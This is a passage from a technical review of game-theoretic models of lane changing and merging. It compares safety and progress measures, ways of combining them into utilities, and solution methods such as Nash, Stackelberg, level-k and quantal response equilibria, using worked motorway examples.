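The simplest safety measure is the gap in metres between the lane changer and the lag car. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that distance measures have the advantage of directly giving a limit for what counts as critical. However, the gap ignores speed, which is why MOBIL uses accelerations instead.

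Time to collision, which dates from work by Hayward in 1972, is the gap divided by the closing speed, in seconds. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, find it well suited to one car following another, where automatic emergency brakes can use it. It works less well when the predicted paths do not meet, because it is then infinite. Before a lane change the two cars are in different lanes, so the modeller has to calculate it as if the lane changer had already moved over. Even then, it is infinite whenever the lag car is no faster than the lane changer, however close the two cars are. For situations other than car-following, Westhofen and colleagues advise combining several measures, much as Kang and Rakha did when they added headway.

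Required braking is the constant deceleration with which the lag driver would just avoid a collision:

required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

In the motorway example, the lag car is 30 metres behind and 5 metres per second faster, so the required braking is 25/60, or about 0.4 m/s². If the lag driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 25 metres and the required braking rises to 0.5 m/s². Modellers can compare these numbers with what drivers tolerate and brakes can deliver, such as the 4 m/s² limit in MOBIL. Required braking also distinguishes cases with the same time to collision. A lag car 90 metres back and closing at 15 metres per second is also six seconds from a collision, but its driver has to brake three times as hard. Like time to collision, however, required braking shows no danger when a lag car follows very closely at the same speed.

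Another approach is to predict both cars' paths, find the smallest distance between them and convert it to a score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. With parameters invented for illustration, the score for a smallest distance of *d* metres could be

*S* = 2 / (1 + e^(−(*d* − 10)/4)) − 1

This score is zero at 10 metres, approaches 1 at long distances and is −0.85 on contact. The table compares the four measures for three positions of the lag car. The last row assumes that neither car changes speed over the next four seconds.

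| | 30 m behind, 5 m/s faster | 10 m behind, 5 m/s faster | 10 m behind, same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap** | 30 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| **Time to collision** | 6 s | 2 s | infinite |
| **Required braking** | 0.4 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² | 0 |
| **Sigmoid of smallest distance** | 0 | −0.85 | 0 |

The sigmoid gives the same score to a lag car that is 30 metres behind and catching up as to one that stays 10 metres behind, because both are 10 metres away at the closest point. Whether they should score the same depends on what happens after the four seconds, when only the faster car is still closing. The curve is also flat at its ends, so a collision scores only slightly worse than a near miss at two metres, which scores −0.76. A modeller who wants a crash to score much worse has to add a separate term for it.

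*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several ways to penalise collisions when automated cars learn from a numerical reward, which has the same role as a utility. Some designers subtract a fixed amount for any collision, some make the amount depend on the car's speed at impact, and some also penalise near collisions. A fixed amount gives a driver who can no longer avoid a collision no reason to brake. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, therefore suggest measuring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing down before the impact still improves the score substantially.

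### Progress

For a discretionary lane change, the obvious measure of progress is the gain in speed. When traffic is already fast, this measure overstates the benefit to drivers. Going from 20 to 25 metres per second saves ten seconds over a kilometre, while going from 30 to 35 saves less than five. Using time saved instead corrects for this, but it requires an estimate of how long the other lane will stay faster, which neither the driver nor the modeller knows.

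Measuring progress as the distance covered within a fixed period avoids that estimate, but the result depends on the period chosen. A car travels 80 metres in four seconds at 20 metres per second and 100 metres at 25. If the lag driver yields by braking at 2 m/s² from 25 to 20 metres per second, the speeds match after two and a half seconds, when the lag driver has lost about 6 metres. After five seconds the loss is almost 19 metres, and it continues to grow until the lane changer speeds up. A game with a short horizon will therefore understate the loss from yielding. It will also undervalue a lane changer's decision to slow down and move in behind the lag car, because the lane changer loses distance first and benefits later.

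Distance covered also has no upper limit, so a driver in the model always gains by going faster. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2025) instead give each vehicle a goal position and penalise only how far short of it the vehicle is at the end of the planning period, so the vehicle gains nothing by overshooting.

None of these measures captures the urgency of a mandatory lane change. A driver on the acceleration lane may have to merge into slower traffic, so that the gain in speed is negative. The remaining length of the lane needs a term of its own, and a convenient one is the braking needed to stop before the end:

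braking to stop = (speed)² / (2 × remaining distance)

At 20 metres per second, this is 1.3 m/s² with 150 metres left, 2 m/s² with 100 metres and 4 m/s² with 50 metres. The pressure to merge so rises slowly at first and steeply later, as it does with the squared shortfall that Kang and Rakha used. Drivers in the model merge too late if the weight on this term is too low, and force their way in if it is too high. The game of Yu, Tseng and Langari has no such term, and its drivers merge too late.

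### Traffic rules

A rule can enter a utility as a penalty, most simply a fixed amount for breaking the rule. Censi and colleagues show the drawback of a fixed penalty with a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the penalty is 1 for exceeding the limit at any point and 0 otherwise, a driver who has to exceed it briefly has no further reason to limit their speed. Penalising the time spent above the limit gives the driver a reason to slow down again, and multiplying this time by the largest excess speed also discourages driving far above the limit.

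A driver merging into the main lane usually has to give way, and breaks this rule only if the merge forces the lag driver to brake or swerve. A fixed penalty for every merge would punish lawful merges into long gaps, so the rule term should depend on how the lag driver has to respond, for instance on how far the required braking exceeds a comfortable level.

Penalties that only resemble traffic rules can be harmful. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on automated cars that learn from rewards and judged that 13 used rewards based on habits instead of outcomes. One used a penalty for every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a vehicle whose driver is behaving unpredictably.

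The modeller can also ban an action by deleting it from the game. This is safe for things a car cannot physically do, but risky for traffic rules. A driver may have to cross a solid double line to avoid hitting an obstacle, and a model without that action leaves only the collision. Several bans together may leave no action at all, and Lee and colleagues note that such conflicting requirements can make the solver fail. Censi and colleagues do not rule out any outcome, because a car with only bad options must still choose the least bad one.

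The remaining option is to rank the rule above or below the other objectives, so that a driver breaks it only to serve a higher-ranked one. This changes how the whole utility works, and is easier to understand after the two common ways of combining scores into one number.

### A complete specification

*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) describes nearly every part of such a utility, although not for lane changes. It simulates a New York City intersection where a turning car meets either a pedestrian or another car. The players choose at the same moment, every 1.3 seconds, and look four seconds ahead.

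- The safety score is a sigmoid of the smallest distance between the two paths and runs from −1 to 1.
- The progress score rises in proportion to the length of the path and runs from 0 to 1.
- A player who violates the other's right of way loses 0.25 from the safety score.
- Each player has a risk tolerance γ between −1 and 1. If the safety score is at or below −γ, the utility is the safety score. Otherwise it is the progress score.
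- Each round counts half as much as the one before.

Sarkar and colleagues then add a term for what would happen if both players continued on their last path for another four seconds.

The four seconds contain three rounds, so a danger in the third round counts a quarter as much as the same danger in the first. This weighting makes sense if the players can still change course, but it also encourages them to postpone a conflict. A modeller would probably want the weight to fall more slowly for a merge, where the acceleration lane is running out and waiting can make the conflict worse.

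The effect of the 0.25 penalty, measured in metres, depends on how far apart the cars would pass. On the illustrative sigmoid above, it is equivalent to passing about 2 metres closer when the gap would be 12 metres, but more than 12 metres closer when the gap would be 30 metres. Subtracting the penalty from the safety score also makes obedience depend on how much a driver cares about safety, so the model cannot represent a driver who takes risks but strictly respects right of way. A separate rule score would allow for that, but would add another parameter to estimate.

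### Weighted aggregation

Weighted aggregation multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With a safety weight *w* and a progress weight of 1 − *w*, the utility is

*U* = *w* × safety + (1 − *w*) × progress

Suppose merging scores 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for progress, while waiting scores 0.7 and 0.1. For a driver with safety weight *w*, merging is worth 0.8 − 0.6*w* and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.6*w*, so the lane changer merges if *w* is below 0.58. If merging also violates the lag driver's right of way, its safety score falls from 0.2 to −0.05. Merging is then worth 0.8 − 0.85*w*, and the lane changer merges only if *w* is below 0.48. The penalty therefore changes the decision only for drivers whose safety weight is between 0.48 and 0.58.

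#### Mixed units

The meaning of these weights depends on how the scores are scaled. If the modeller stretches the progress scale so that a score of 1 stands for twice the distance, the same two actions score 0.4 and 0.05 for progress, and the lane changer merges only if *w* is below 0.41. A driver with a safety weight of 0.5 would change from merging to waiting, even though the driver and the road are the same. A published weight is therefore of little use without the ranges of the scores.

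Raw measurements make this worse. Jiang, Wu and colleagues, in *Human-like Decision Making for autonomous lane change driving*, model a lane change as a game in which one vehicle moves first and both minimise a cost. The lengthwise part of the safety cost is the sum of the squared closing speed and the inverse of the squared gap, each multiplied by its own coefficient. In the motorway example, the speed term is 25 and the gap term about 0.001 before the coefficients are applied. With equal coefficients, the gap would hardly affect the decision even at three metres. NGSIM records positions in feet, and converting its data to metres changes the ratio of the two terms more than a hundredfold. The coefficients therefore have units, so they can't be transferred to a dataset that uses different ones without conversion. Dividing each measurement by a reference value first, such as a comfortable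 gap or closing speed, avoids the problem.

Jiang and colleagues also use weights to describe driving styles. An aggressive driver gives 20% of the weight to safety, 70% to efficiency and 10% to comfort, while a cautious one gives 75%, 10% and 15%. These weights apply to costs on different scales, and the paper gives no formula for the separate efficiency cost, so the aggressive driver may not care three and a half times as much about efficiency as about safety.

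#### Double counting

A utility counts something twice if two of its terms measure the same outcome. Suppose a modeller gives equal weights to the gap, the time to collision and progress, and the first two produce the same scores, 0.2 for merging and 0.7 for waiting. Safety now has two thirds of the weight, which is above the limit of 0.58, so the lane changer waits. With only one safety measure and equal weights, safety would have had half the weight and the lane changer would have merged. Knox and colleagues list redundant terms as one of eight warning signs in a reward function and recommend removing them. That is too strict for measures that only partly overlap. Headway and time to collision both depend on the gap, but each reveals dangers that the other does not. It is safer to combine such measures into one safety score before weighing it against progress.

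Jiang and colleagues' cost function also double counts, though less deliberately. To the costs for safety, comfort and efficiency they add a "human-like" cost learned from NGSIM recordings. It includes speed, acceleration, the headways in front and behind, and collisions, much of which the other costs already cover. Adding it made the automated car's path slightly more similar to the paths of ten volunteers, raising average similarity by between 0.02 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Double counting does not necessarily make a model's predictions worse, since fitted weights can compensate for it, but the weight labelled "safety" then no longer shows how much safety matters.

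The end of the acceleration lane also appears twice in Kang and Rakha's payoffs. It shortens the time that counts as safe, which raises the safety score for merging, and it has its own term. This overlap may be one reason the fitted weight on that term changed so much between two versions that predicted almost equally well.

#### The price of a crash

If the utility is a weighted sum with a finite penalty for a crash, the driver will always accept some risk of a crash to save time. Suppose that merging now saves five seconds, each second is worth one unit and the penalty for a crash is 1,000 units. The lane changer is indifferent when the probability of a crash is 5/1,000, so this driver will accept up to one crash in 200 merges. To lower the limit to one in a million, the penalty would have to equal the value of five million seconds, or about 58 days.

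Knox and colleagues recommend calculating such indifference points and comparing them with a level of risk that people would accept. Most of the published reward functions they examined failed this test. They also suggest using money as the common unit. If time is worth €18 an hour and a crash costs €100,000, five seconds are worth 2.5 cents, and the driver accepts one crash in four million merges to save five seconds on each. These amounts are illustrative, but they are easier to dispute than a weight of 0.58.

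Fixed limits on the scores make it hard to see how much safety the model gives up for progress. Suppose safety has weight *w* and ranges from −1 to 1, while progress has weight 1 − *w* and can reach 1. A certain crash with full progress is then worth 1 − 2*w*, while waiting in perfect safety with no progress is worth *w*. A driver with a safety weight below one third prefers the crash, provided the model still counts progress along the whole planned path. An infinite crash penalty does not solve this, because every action on a road, including waiting, carries some risk. Every action would have a utility of minus infinity, and the model could not choose between them.

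### Threshold aggregation

In threshold aggregation, the driver judges an action by its safety score unless it is safe enough, and otherwise by its progress. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, define it with a threshold *t*, which they call the safety aspiration level:

*U* = safety, if safety ≤ *t*

*U* = progress, if safety > *t*

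The idea comes from a well-established theory in traffic psychology that drivers keep to a level of risk they find tolerable. Once the risk is below that level, they have no reason to give up time for more safety. A weighted sum cannot describe such a driver, because more safety always increases the total.

But the formula can fail badly because it compares a safety score for one action with a progress score for another. The table applies the formula to the same merge.

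| | Safety | Progress | *U*, threshold 0.5 | *U*, threshold 0 | *U*, threshold 0 and right-of-way penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merge** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 (safety) | 0.8 (progress) | −0.05 (safety) |
| **Wait** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 (progress) | 0.1 (progress) | 0.1 (progress) |
| **Choice** | | | Merge | Merge | Wait |

With a threshold of 0.5, merging is too dangerous for this driver and waiting is safe enough. The driver merges anyway, because the safety score for merging, 0.2, is higher than the progress score for waiting, 0.1. With a threshold of 0, the driver also merges, but for a coherent reason, since 0.2 is now safe enough and merging brings more progress.

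If safety runs from −1 to 1 and progress from 0 to 1, a threshold at or below zero avoids the failure. An action that fails the safety test then has a utility of zero or less, while one that passes has a utility of at least zero, so an unsafe action can at best tie with a safe one at zero. More generally, the threshold must not be higher than the lowest possible progress score. The 2023 paper illustrates its method with a turning car whose progress can be as low as −0.5. Even a threshold of 0 is too high for that car, because an unsafe action that scores −0.3 would beat a safe one that scores −0.5.

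In the 2021 simulations, Sarkar and colleagues used risk tolerances of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to thresholds of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Only the threshold of 0.5 can produce the error. With a threshold of 1, the driver judges every action by safety, so values on the two scales are never compared. They report that cars with a risk tolerance of −0.5 were the most likely to claim their right of way and then give it up when the other car kept coming. They attribute this to the drivers' moderate caution, which is plausible, but −0.5 is also the only setting that the faulty comparison affects. The problem may be smaller in practice than in simulation, since the thresholds they later inferred from recorded drivers average close to zero.

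A modeller who wants a higher threshold can compare actions in two stages. The first stage ranks any action that passes the safety test above any action that fails it. The second compares two passing actions on progress and two failing actions on safety. Under this rule, the driver in the example with a threshold of 0.5 waits. Adding 1 to the progress score of every passing action has the same effect, because it makes the lowest passing utility as high as the highest safety score. The size of this bonus matters in models where drivers sometimes choose the worse action, because these mistakes become rarer as the difference in utility grows.

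Even a well-chosen threshold has side effects. With a threshold of 0, merging is worth 0.8 if its safety score is 0.01 and −0.01 if its safety score is −0.01. On the illustrative sigmoid, only 16 centimetres separate these scores, so a small measurement error can reverse the decision and make it switch back and forth between steps. The right-of-way penalty also works only near or below the threshold. Lowering a merge's safety score from 0.6 to 0.35, for example, has no effect, because the score is still above the threshold and the driver still judges the merge by progress.

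### Ranked objectives

Ranking the objectives removes the need to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. In this lexicographic order, the driver compares two actions on the most important objective and considers the next one only if they are equal on the first, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which avoiding collisions is an absolute requirement, followed by obeying the speed limit and then reaching the destination. The car would therefore break the speed limit to avoid a collision but not to arrive on time.

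A strict ranking does not work with a graded safety score. If safety comes first, waiting at 0.7 beats merging at 0.699 however long the wait, and progress matters only in an exact tie, so the driver would hardly ever merge. The "rulebooks" that Censi and colleagues developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars avoid this by measuring violations instead of safety. Each rule gives a number that is zero when the car complies fully. If the rule is to stay at least 10 metres from other cars, gaps of 12 and 40 metres both score zero, and the next rule determines the choice. The two-stage threshold comparison is a ranking of this kind.

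Zanardi and colleagues brought ranking into games with their urban driving games of 2021. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes these games as having two levels, with a shared aim of avoiding collisions ranked above each driver's personal costs. Lee and colleagues allow any number of levels, and the order can differ between players. In one of their examples, an ambulance ranks reaching its goal above obeying the speed limit, while the car in front of it ranks the speed limit higher. The car still briefly exceeds the limit to avoid being hit, because both vehicles have to avoid a collision whatever their ranking.

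Lee and colleagues tested whether large weights, which seem easier to use than a ranking, can give an objective priority. In 94 simulated situations with an ambulance behind two cars, they gave the three objectives weights of 1, α and α², with α as high as 50. The weighted games did not consistently match the ranked game on the most important objective. In one situation they examined closely, the ambulance ended up farther from its goal with α at 30 or 50 than with some smaller values. They attribute this to numerical problems, because a solver becomes unreliable when some terms count 2,500 times as much as others. The finding applies to games with continuous accelerations. In a game with only a handful of actions, a large enough weight reproduces the ranking exactly. In the merging example, any safety weight above 0.58 is enough.

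Ranking also adds computation. The size of Lee and colleagues' problem grows exponentially with the number of levels, and their method failed to find a solution in another six situations where the weighted versions found one. De las Heras Molins and colleagues reduce the computation by letting each vehicle optimise in turn while the others' plans stay fixed, which gives approximate solutions.

A complete ranking also forces the modeller to decide questions that the law leaves open. Traffic law may not settle, for example, whether it is worse for a merging driver to make the lag driver brake or to stop at the end of the acceleration lane. Zanardi and colleagues' *Posetal Games* (2022) therefore allows a partial order, in which some objectives are not ranked relative to each other. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle. It can stop, squeeze past within its lane,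 or cross the lane boundary and keep its distance. Getting past matters most, but keeping a clear distance and staying in lane are not ranked relative to each other. Both ways of passing are then better than stopping, and neither is better than the other. A modeller who wants a definite answer can rank one of the two rules above the other.

Lercher and colleagues prove that adding such priorities can remove equilibria from a game but never create new ones, so a regulator could set a basic order and a manufacturer could refine it without introducing behaviour that the basic order excludes. Weights offer no such guarantee, because changing one can alter the outcome in ways that are hard to predict. They applied their method to seven encounters between up to four ships, whose collision rules cover only two vessels at a time. For every broken rule, they could show that either a conflicting requirement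 had forced the violation or no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule. Being able to account for violations in this way would be valuable in an automated car. Showing that human drivers rank their objectives would still require a comparison with recorded driving.

The same proof implies that a partial order can leave a game with more equilibria than a complete order would. The merging game on one table already had two equilibria, so leaving some priorities unranked makes it harder to predict which driver goes first.

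## Solving the game and choosing between several answers

Once the modeller has filled in the payoff table with utilities, they need a solution method, a procedure for predicting the drivers' choices from their payoffs. The next table applies the common methods to the merging game from the first section. Its column headings repeat the payoffs, with the lane changer's first.

| | Merge/yield (3, 1) | Merge/hold (−5, −4) | Wait/yield (0, 0) | Wait/hold (0, 2) |
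|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed Nash equilibrium** | 18% | 11% | 45% | 27% |
| **Stackelberg, lane changer leads** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Stackelberg, lag driver leads** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Level-k, both drivers level 1** | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Level-k, both drivers level 2** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Quantal response, λ = 0.5** | 51% | 14% | 27% | 7% |

The payoffs are the same in every row, yet each of the four outcomes is predicted with certainty by at least one method. The methods differ in what they assume each driver believes about the other.

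### Mixed strategies

Besides the equilibria merge/yield and wait/hold, the game has one in which both drivers choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the lane changer merges and *q* the probability that the lag driver yields. A driver is willing to randomise only if both actions have the same expected payoff, which happens at the belief thresholds given in the first section. For the lane changer, merging must be worth 0, like waiting:

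3*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 0, which gives *q* = 5/8

For the lag driver, yielding is worth *p* and holding is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 4*p*:

*p* = 2 − 6*p*, which gives *p* = 2/7

The lane changer therefore merges while the lag driver holds in 2/7 × 3/8, or about 11%, of encounters. In 45%, the lane changer waits while the lag driver yields, and both lose time. The lane changer's average payoff is 0, no more than it would get by always waiting. The lag driver's is 2/7, less than in either of the other equilibria.

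Mixed strategies can describe traffic even if no driver chooses at random. Drivers mostly meet strangers, so *p* can stand for the share of lane changers who would merge in this position. The lag driver then needs to know that share, but not whether the driver alongside is one of those who would merge.

The way the probabilities respond to payoffs is harder to accept, because each driver's probability depends only on the other driver's payoffs. If the lane changer's penalty for a failed merge rises from 5 to 20, the lane changer still merges in two cases out of seven, but the lag driver yields 87% of the time instead of 63%. Raising the penalty therefore doesn't make lane changers more careful, as a modeller might expect. The equilibrium is also fragile. With the original penalty, a lane changer who thinks the chance of yielding is slightly above 5/8 does best to merge every time, so drivers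 who learn from experience would tend to move towards one of the other two equilibria.

Sarkar and colleagues treat wait/yield, where both drivers hesitate, as a momentary deadlock that ends when one of them proceeds, with or without the right of way, or takes another path. If the two drivers in the table drew their actions again whenever both had hesitated, 19% of encounters would eventually end in merge/hold. Randomness can also help to break a deadlock. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) considers automated cars that have all stopped at a crossing with no clear priority. Fixed rules cannot guarantee that one of them will go, so a waiting car abandons the equilibrium and pulls away with a probability of 0.25.

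### Stackelberg solutions and commitment

The Stackelberg solution applies to the sequential game described earlier, in which the leader moves first and the follower chooses the best reply. In the merging game, whoever leads gets their preferred outcome. The leader has to know the follower's payoffs well enough to predict the reply, while the follower only has to know their own payoffs and see what the leader has done.

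Lin and Tian call it natural to treat the lane changer as the leader, because the vehicle that initiates the change commits to a plan and the others adjust. But a lane changer who can still pull back is not committed and will pull back if the lag driver does not make room, so a lag driver who knows this has no reason to yield.

The commitment doesn't have to be complete, however. Let *r* be the chance, in the lag driver's view, that the lane changer will pull back if the lag driver holds. Holding is then worth

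2*r* − 4(1 − *r*) = 6*r* − 4

and yielding is worth 1. The lag driver yields unless *r* is above five in six. With these payoffs, a lane changer can therefore succeed by edging over as long as the lag driver sees at least one chance in six that they will not stop. The lag driver has to notice the movement, of course, and has a way to commit as well. Once the lag car is level with the lane changer, the gap no longer exists.

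Assigning the wrong leader can be worse than assigning none. If both drivers think they lead, the lane changer merges and the lag driver does not yield, and if both think they follow, each waits for the other. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) models a lane change as a leader-follower game but uses a simultaneous game when it is unclear who leads.

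*Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses the same cost functions to find both a Nash and a Stackelberg solution. In one simulated merge, the lane changer's lane is ending, and a slower car is 2 metres behind in the target lane. A lane changer with a normal driving style moves over after 5.0 seconds in the Nash solution and 5.4 in the Stackelberg solution. An aggressive driver does so after 2.2 and 2.7 seconds, and a cautious one after 7.0 and 7.2. In this merge, the driving style, set by the cost weights, affects the timing far more than the solution method does. However, the cautious driver's speed when moving over differs between the methods, at 17 metres per second in one solution and 11 in the other.

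The paper's case for the Stackelberg solution is that it lowers the lane changer's costs, by 20 to 22% for the normal style. This advantage largely follows from how the Stackelberg game is defined. The leader can always choose its action from a Nash equilibrium, and if the follower has only one best reply, that reply completes the equilibrium. In a single game of this kind, the leader therefore never does worse than in the Nash solution. The lower costs show how much the lane changer gains if the other driver agrees to follow, but not whether the other driver would agree.

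### Yoo and Langari's models

In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, Yoo and Langari (2020) built a complete driver model around the Stackelberg solution. On a three-lane road, the lane changer chooses first, then the nearest drivers behind in the two adjacent lanes choose one after the other. Each of the three drivers can go left, straight or right, which makes 27 combinations.

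A driver's utility is the sum of two distances. One is the free space ahead in the chosen lane, up to the distance the driver can see. The other applies only to a lane change and measures whether the gap behind is long enough:

gap − (closing speed × *T*) − *D*

Here *D* is the distance needed to change lanes and *T* is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, which is shorter for aggressive drivers. If *D* is 10 metres, a value chosen for illustration, the 30-metre gap in the motorway example is worth 15 metres to a driver with a *T* of one second and 5 metres to a more cautious driver with a *T* of three.

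The model solves the game backwards. For each pair of actions by the leader and the first follower, it finds the second follower's best reply. It then finds the first follower's best reply to each action by the leader, taking the second follower into account, and finally the leader's best action. A follower may have two equally good replies, and the leader then assumes the one that is worse for the leader:

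leader's action = the action with the highest *worst-case* utility over the followers' best replies

In the table's game, suppose the lag driver dislikes yielding so much that yielding to a merge is worth −4, the same as holding. A pessimistic leader expects −5 from merging and waits, while an optimistic one expects 3 and merges. To settle ties among the followers' replies, Yoo and Langari assume that a driver who is indifferent between going straight and changing lanes goes straight.

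#### Every driver as a leader

Unusually, every driver in the model leads a game of their own. Each calculates the others' replies from their own point of view, without sharing payoffs. Yoo and Langari point out that the followers may therefore not reply as the leader expects. They think this makes the model more realistic but concede that it fits poorly with the idea of an equilibrium. With the payoffs in the table, two such drivers would end up in the merge/hold conflict. The game itself does not prevent this, but a separate controller gives Yoo and Langari's drivers some protection by continually adjusting speed and headway.

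In Yoo and Langari's simulations, a fast car approached from 50 metres behind in the lane the lane changer wanted. With two normal drivers, the lane changer moved over and the faster driver then passed in the lane it had just left. Two aggressive drivers did the same sooner and came closer to a collision. When the approaching driver was cautious and the lane changer aggressive, the approaching driver did not try to overtake and kept a safer distance. With two cautious drivers, neither changed lanes. Yoo and Langari also compared simulated crashes with those in a US study of 100 instrumented cars, but they describe the comparison as qualitative.

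#### The merging version

Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, adapted the model to on-ramps. This game has two players, and each can go left or go straight. The lag driver's possible response is thus to move over a lane, the very action that Kang and Rakha excluded, while the speed controller takes care of braking. A driver who stays on the ramp now also pays a cost that grows as the acceleration lane runs out:

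*D* + (own speed × *T*) − distance to the end of the lane

If the solution is not to merge yet, the lane changer plays a second game, using predicted positions, to decide whether to speed up and merge further ahead or slow down and merge further back. The car at the new gap then becomes the opponent. The program repeats the calculation at set intervals and breaks ties in favour of the safer action.

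In one simulation, the lane changer drove at 70 km/h beside traffic travelling at 80 km/h. Aggressive and normal lane changers merged in front of the nearest competing car. A cautious one slowed down, merged two cars further back and then moved to the middle lane for more space. In tests with a very cautious driver in the main lane, a normal lane changer disturbed traffic least, while very timid and very aggressive ones made that driver slow down more.

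The formulas alone do not produce this caution. Each additional second of *T* lowers the value of merging by the closing speed and the value of staying by the lane changer's own speed. In the motorway example these reductions are 5 and 20 metres, so a longer *T* makes merging more attractive relative to staying. Other parts of the model, such as the headway term or the second game, must explain why Yoo and Langari's cautious drivers merged late. Anyone who reuses the utilities without those parts should check whether more aggressive drivers still merge earlier.

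Yoo and Langari see the Stackelberg solution's definite answer as an advantage over the Nash solution, especially for a vehicle that has to decide in real time. But a Nash model with a fixed rule for choosing between equilibria would also give a definite answer.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models drop the assumption that drivers' expectations are correct. A level-0 driver acts without thinking about the other driver. A level-1 driver gives the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 driver to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

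Suppose level-0 drivers choose each action half the time. A level-1 lane changer expects 3 × ½ − 5 × ½ = −1 from merging and 0 from waiting, and so waits. A level-1 lag driver expects ½ from yielding and 2 × ½ − 4 × ½ = −1 from holding, and so yields. A level-2 lane changer expects the lag driver to yield, and merges. A level-2 lag driver expects the lane changer to wait, and holds.

| | Lag driver level 1 | Lag driver level 2 |
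|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer level 1** | Wait/yield | Wait/hold |
| **Lane changer level 2** | Merge/yield | Merge/hold |

Two level-1 drivers each give way to the other, and two level-2 drivers come into conflict because each expects the other to give way. The drivers reach an equilibrium only when their levels differ. Higher levels add no new behaviour, since level-3 drivers act like level-1 drivers and level-4 drivers like level-2 drivers. If half of all drivers were level 1 and half level 2, each of the four outcomes would occur in a quarter of encounters.

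This model suits merging, where drivers have only a second or two to decide and little time to reason about what the other thinks they think. It also explains conflicts between drivers who both reason sensibly. It needs no rule for choosing between equilibria, but it depends heavily on how level-0 drivers behave, which the modeller has to assume. Sarkar and Czarnecki consider it unrealistic for a driver to act purely at random and suggest two alternatives, an optimist who picks the action with the best possible result and a pessimist who picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad.

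In the table, optimistic level-0 drivers merge and hold, so level-1 drivers wait and yield, as before. If level-0 drivers are pessimistic, they wait and yield, so level-1 drivers merge and hold. The level-1 prediction therefore changes from mutual hesitation to conflict, even though the payoffs are the same.

What "level-1 driver" means depends on how level 0 is defined, and studies of intersections define it in different ways. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), level-0 vehicles treat all others as stationary obstacles. In *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019), a level-0 vehicle is aggressive and assumes that all others will give way. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) has cautious level-1 drivers, who expect others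 to be aggressive, and leaves out level 2 because it would behave much like level 0. The table shows the same alternation when level-0 drivers are optimists.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, drivers make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The usual version is the logit form:

probability of an action = e^(λ × its expected payoff) / sum of the same expression over all actions

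With the payoffs in the table, merging is worth 8*q* − 5 more than waiting, and yielding is worth 7*p* − 2 more than holding. The two probabilities are therefore

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(8*q* − 5)))

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(7*p* − 2)))

Each probability depends on the other, so the solution is a pair of values that reproduces itself. One way to find it is to start from a guess, calculate both probabilities and put the results back into the formulas. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, start from equal probabilities for all actions. With λ = 0.5, the same start gives these values for the merge:

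| Round | Lane changer merges | Lag driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **1** | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| **2** | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| **3** | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| **4** | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| **Final value** | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The numbers swing back and forth and settle after about 20 rounds. The probability that one driver merges while the other holds is then 0.65 × 0.22, or about 14%.

A value of λ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. λ can also vary within a model. Lian and colleagues make it depend on each car's distance from the point where the paths cross, arguing that drivers' rationality depends on how much danger they perceive.

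Errors of this kind are plausible on a road, where drivers misjudge speeds and have little time. QRE also gives every outcome some probability, so a single recorded conflict does not refute it. But it requires each driver to know exactly how often the other will err, which is a stronger assumption about beliefs than the name "bounded rationality" suggests. *S Equilibrium* (2023) calls QRE "a model of choices not beliefs".

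Sarkar and Czarnecki use a variant without this requirement. Each driver reasons about the other's pure equilibrium actions, then makes errors in choosing their own, which become rarer as the loss relative to an equilibrium grows. In the merging table, this variant does not favour either equilibrium. Merging belongs to one and waiting to the other, so neither counts as an error and each has a probability of one half, whatever λ is. The lag driver's two actions are also equally likely, so one driver merges while the other holds in 25% of encounters.

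#### When several solutions return

With λ = 0.5 the equations have one solution. Once λ passes roughly 0.74 they have three. With λ = 1, these are:

- the lane changer merges in 2% of encounters and the lag driver yields in 13%, which is close to wait/hold;
- they do so in 29% and 52%, which is nearer the mixed equilibrium;
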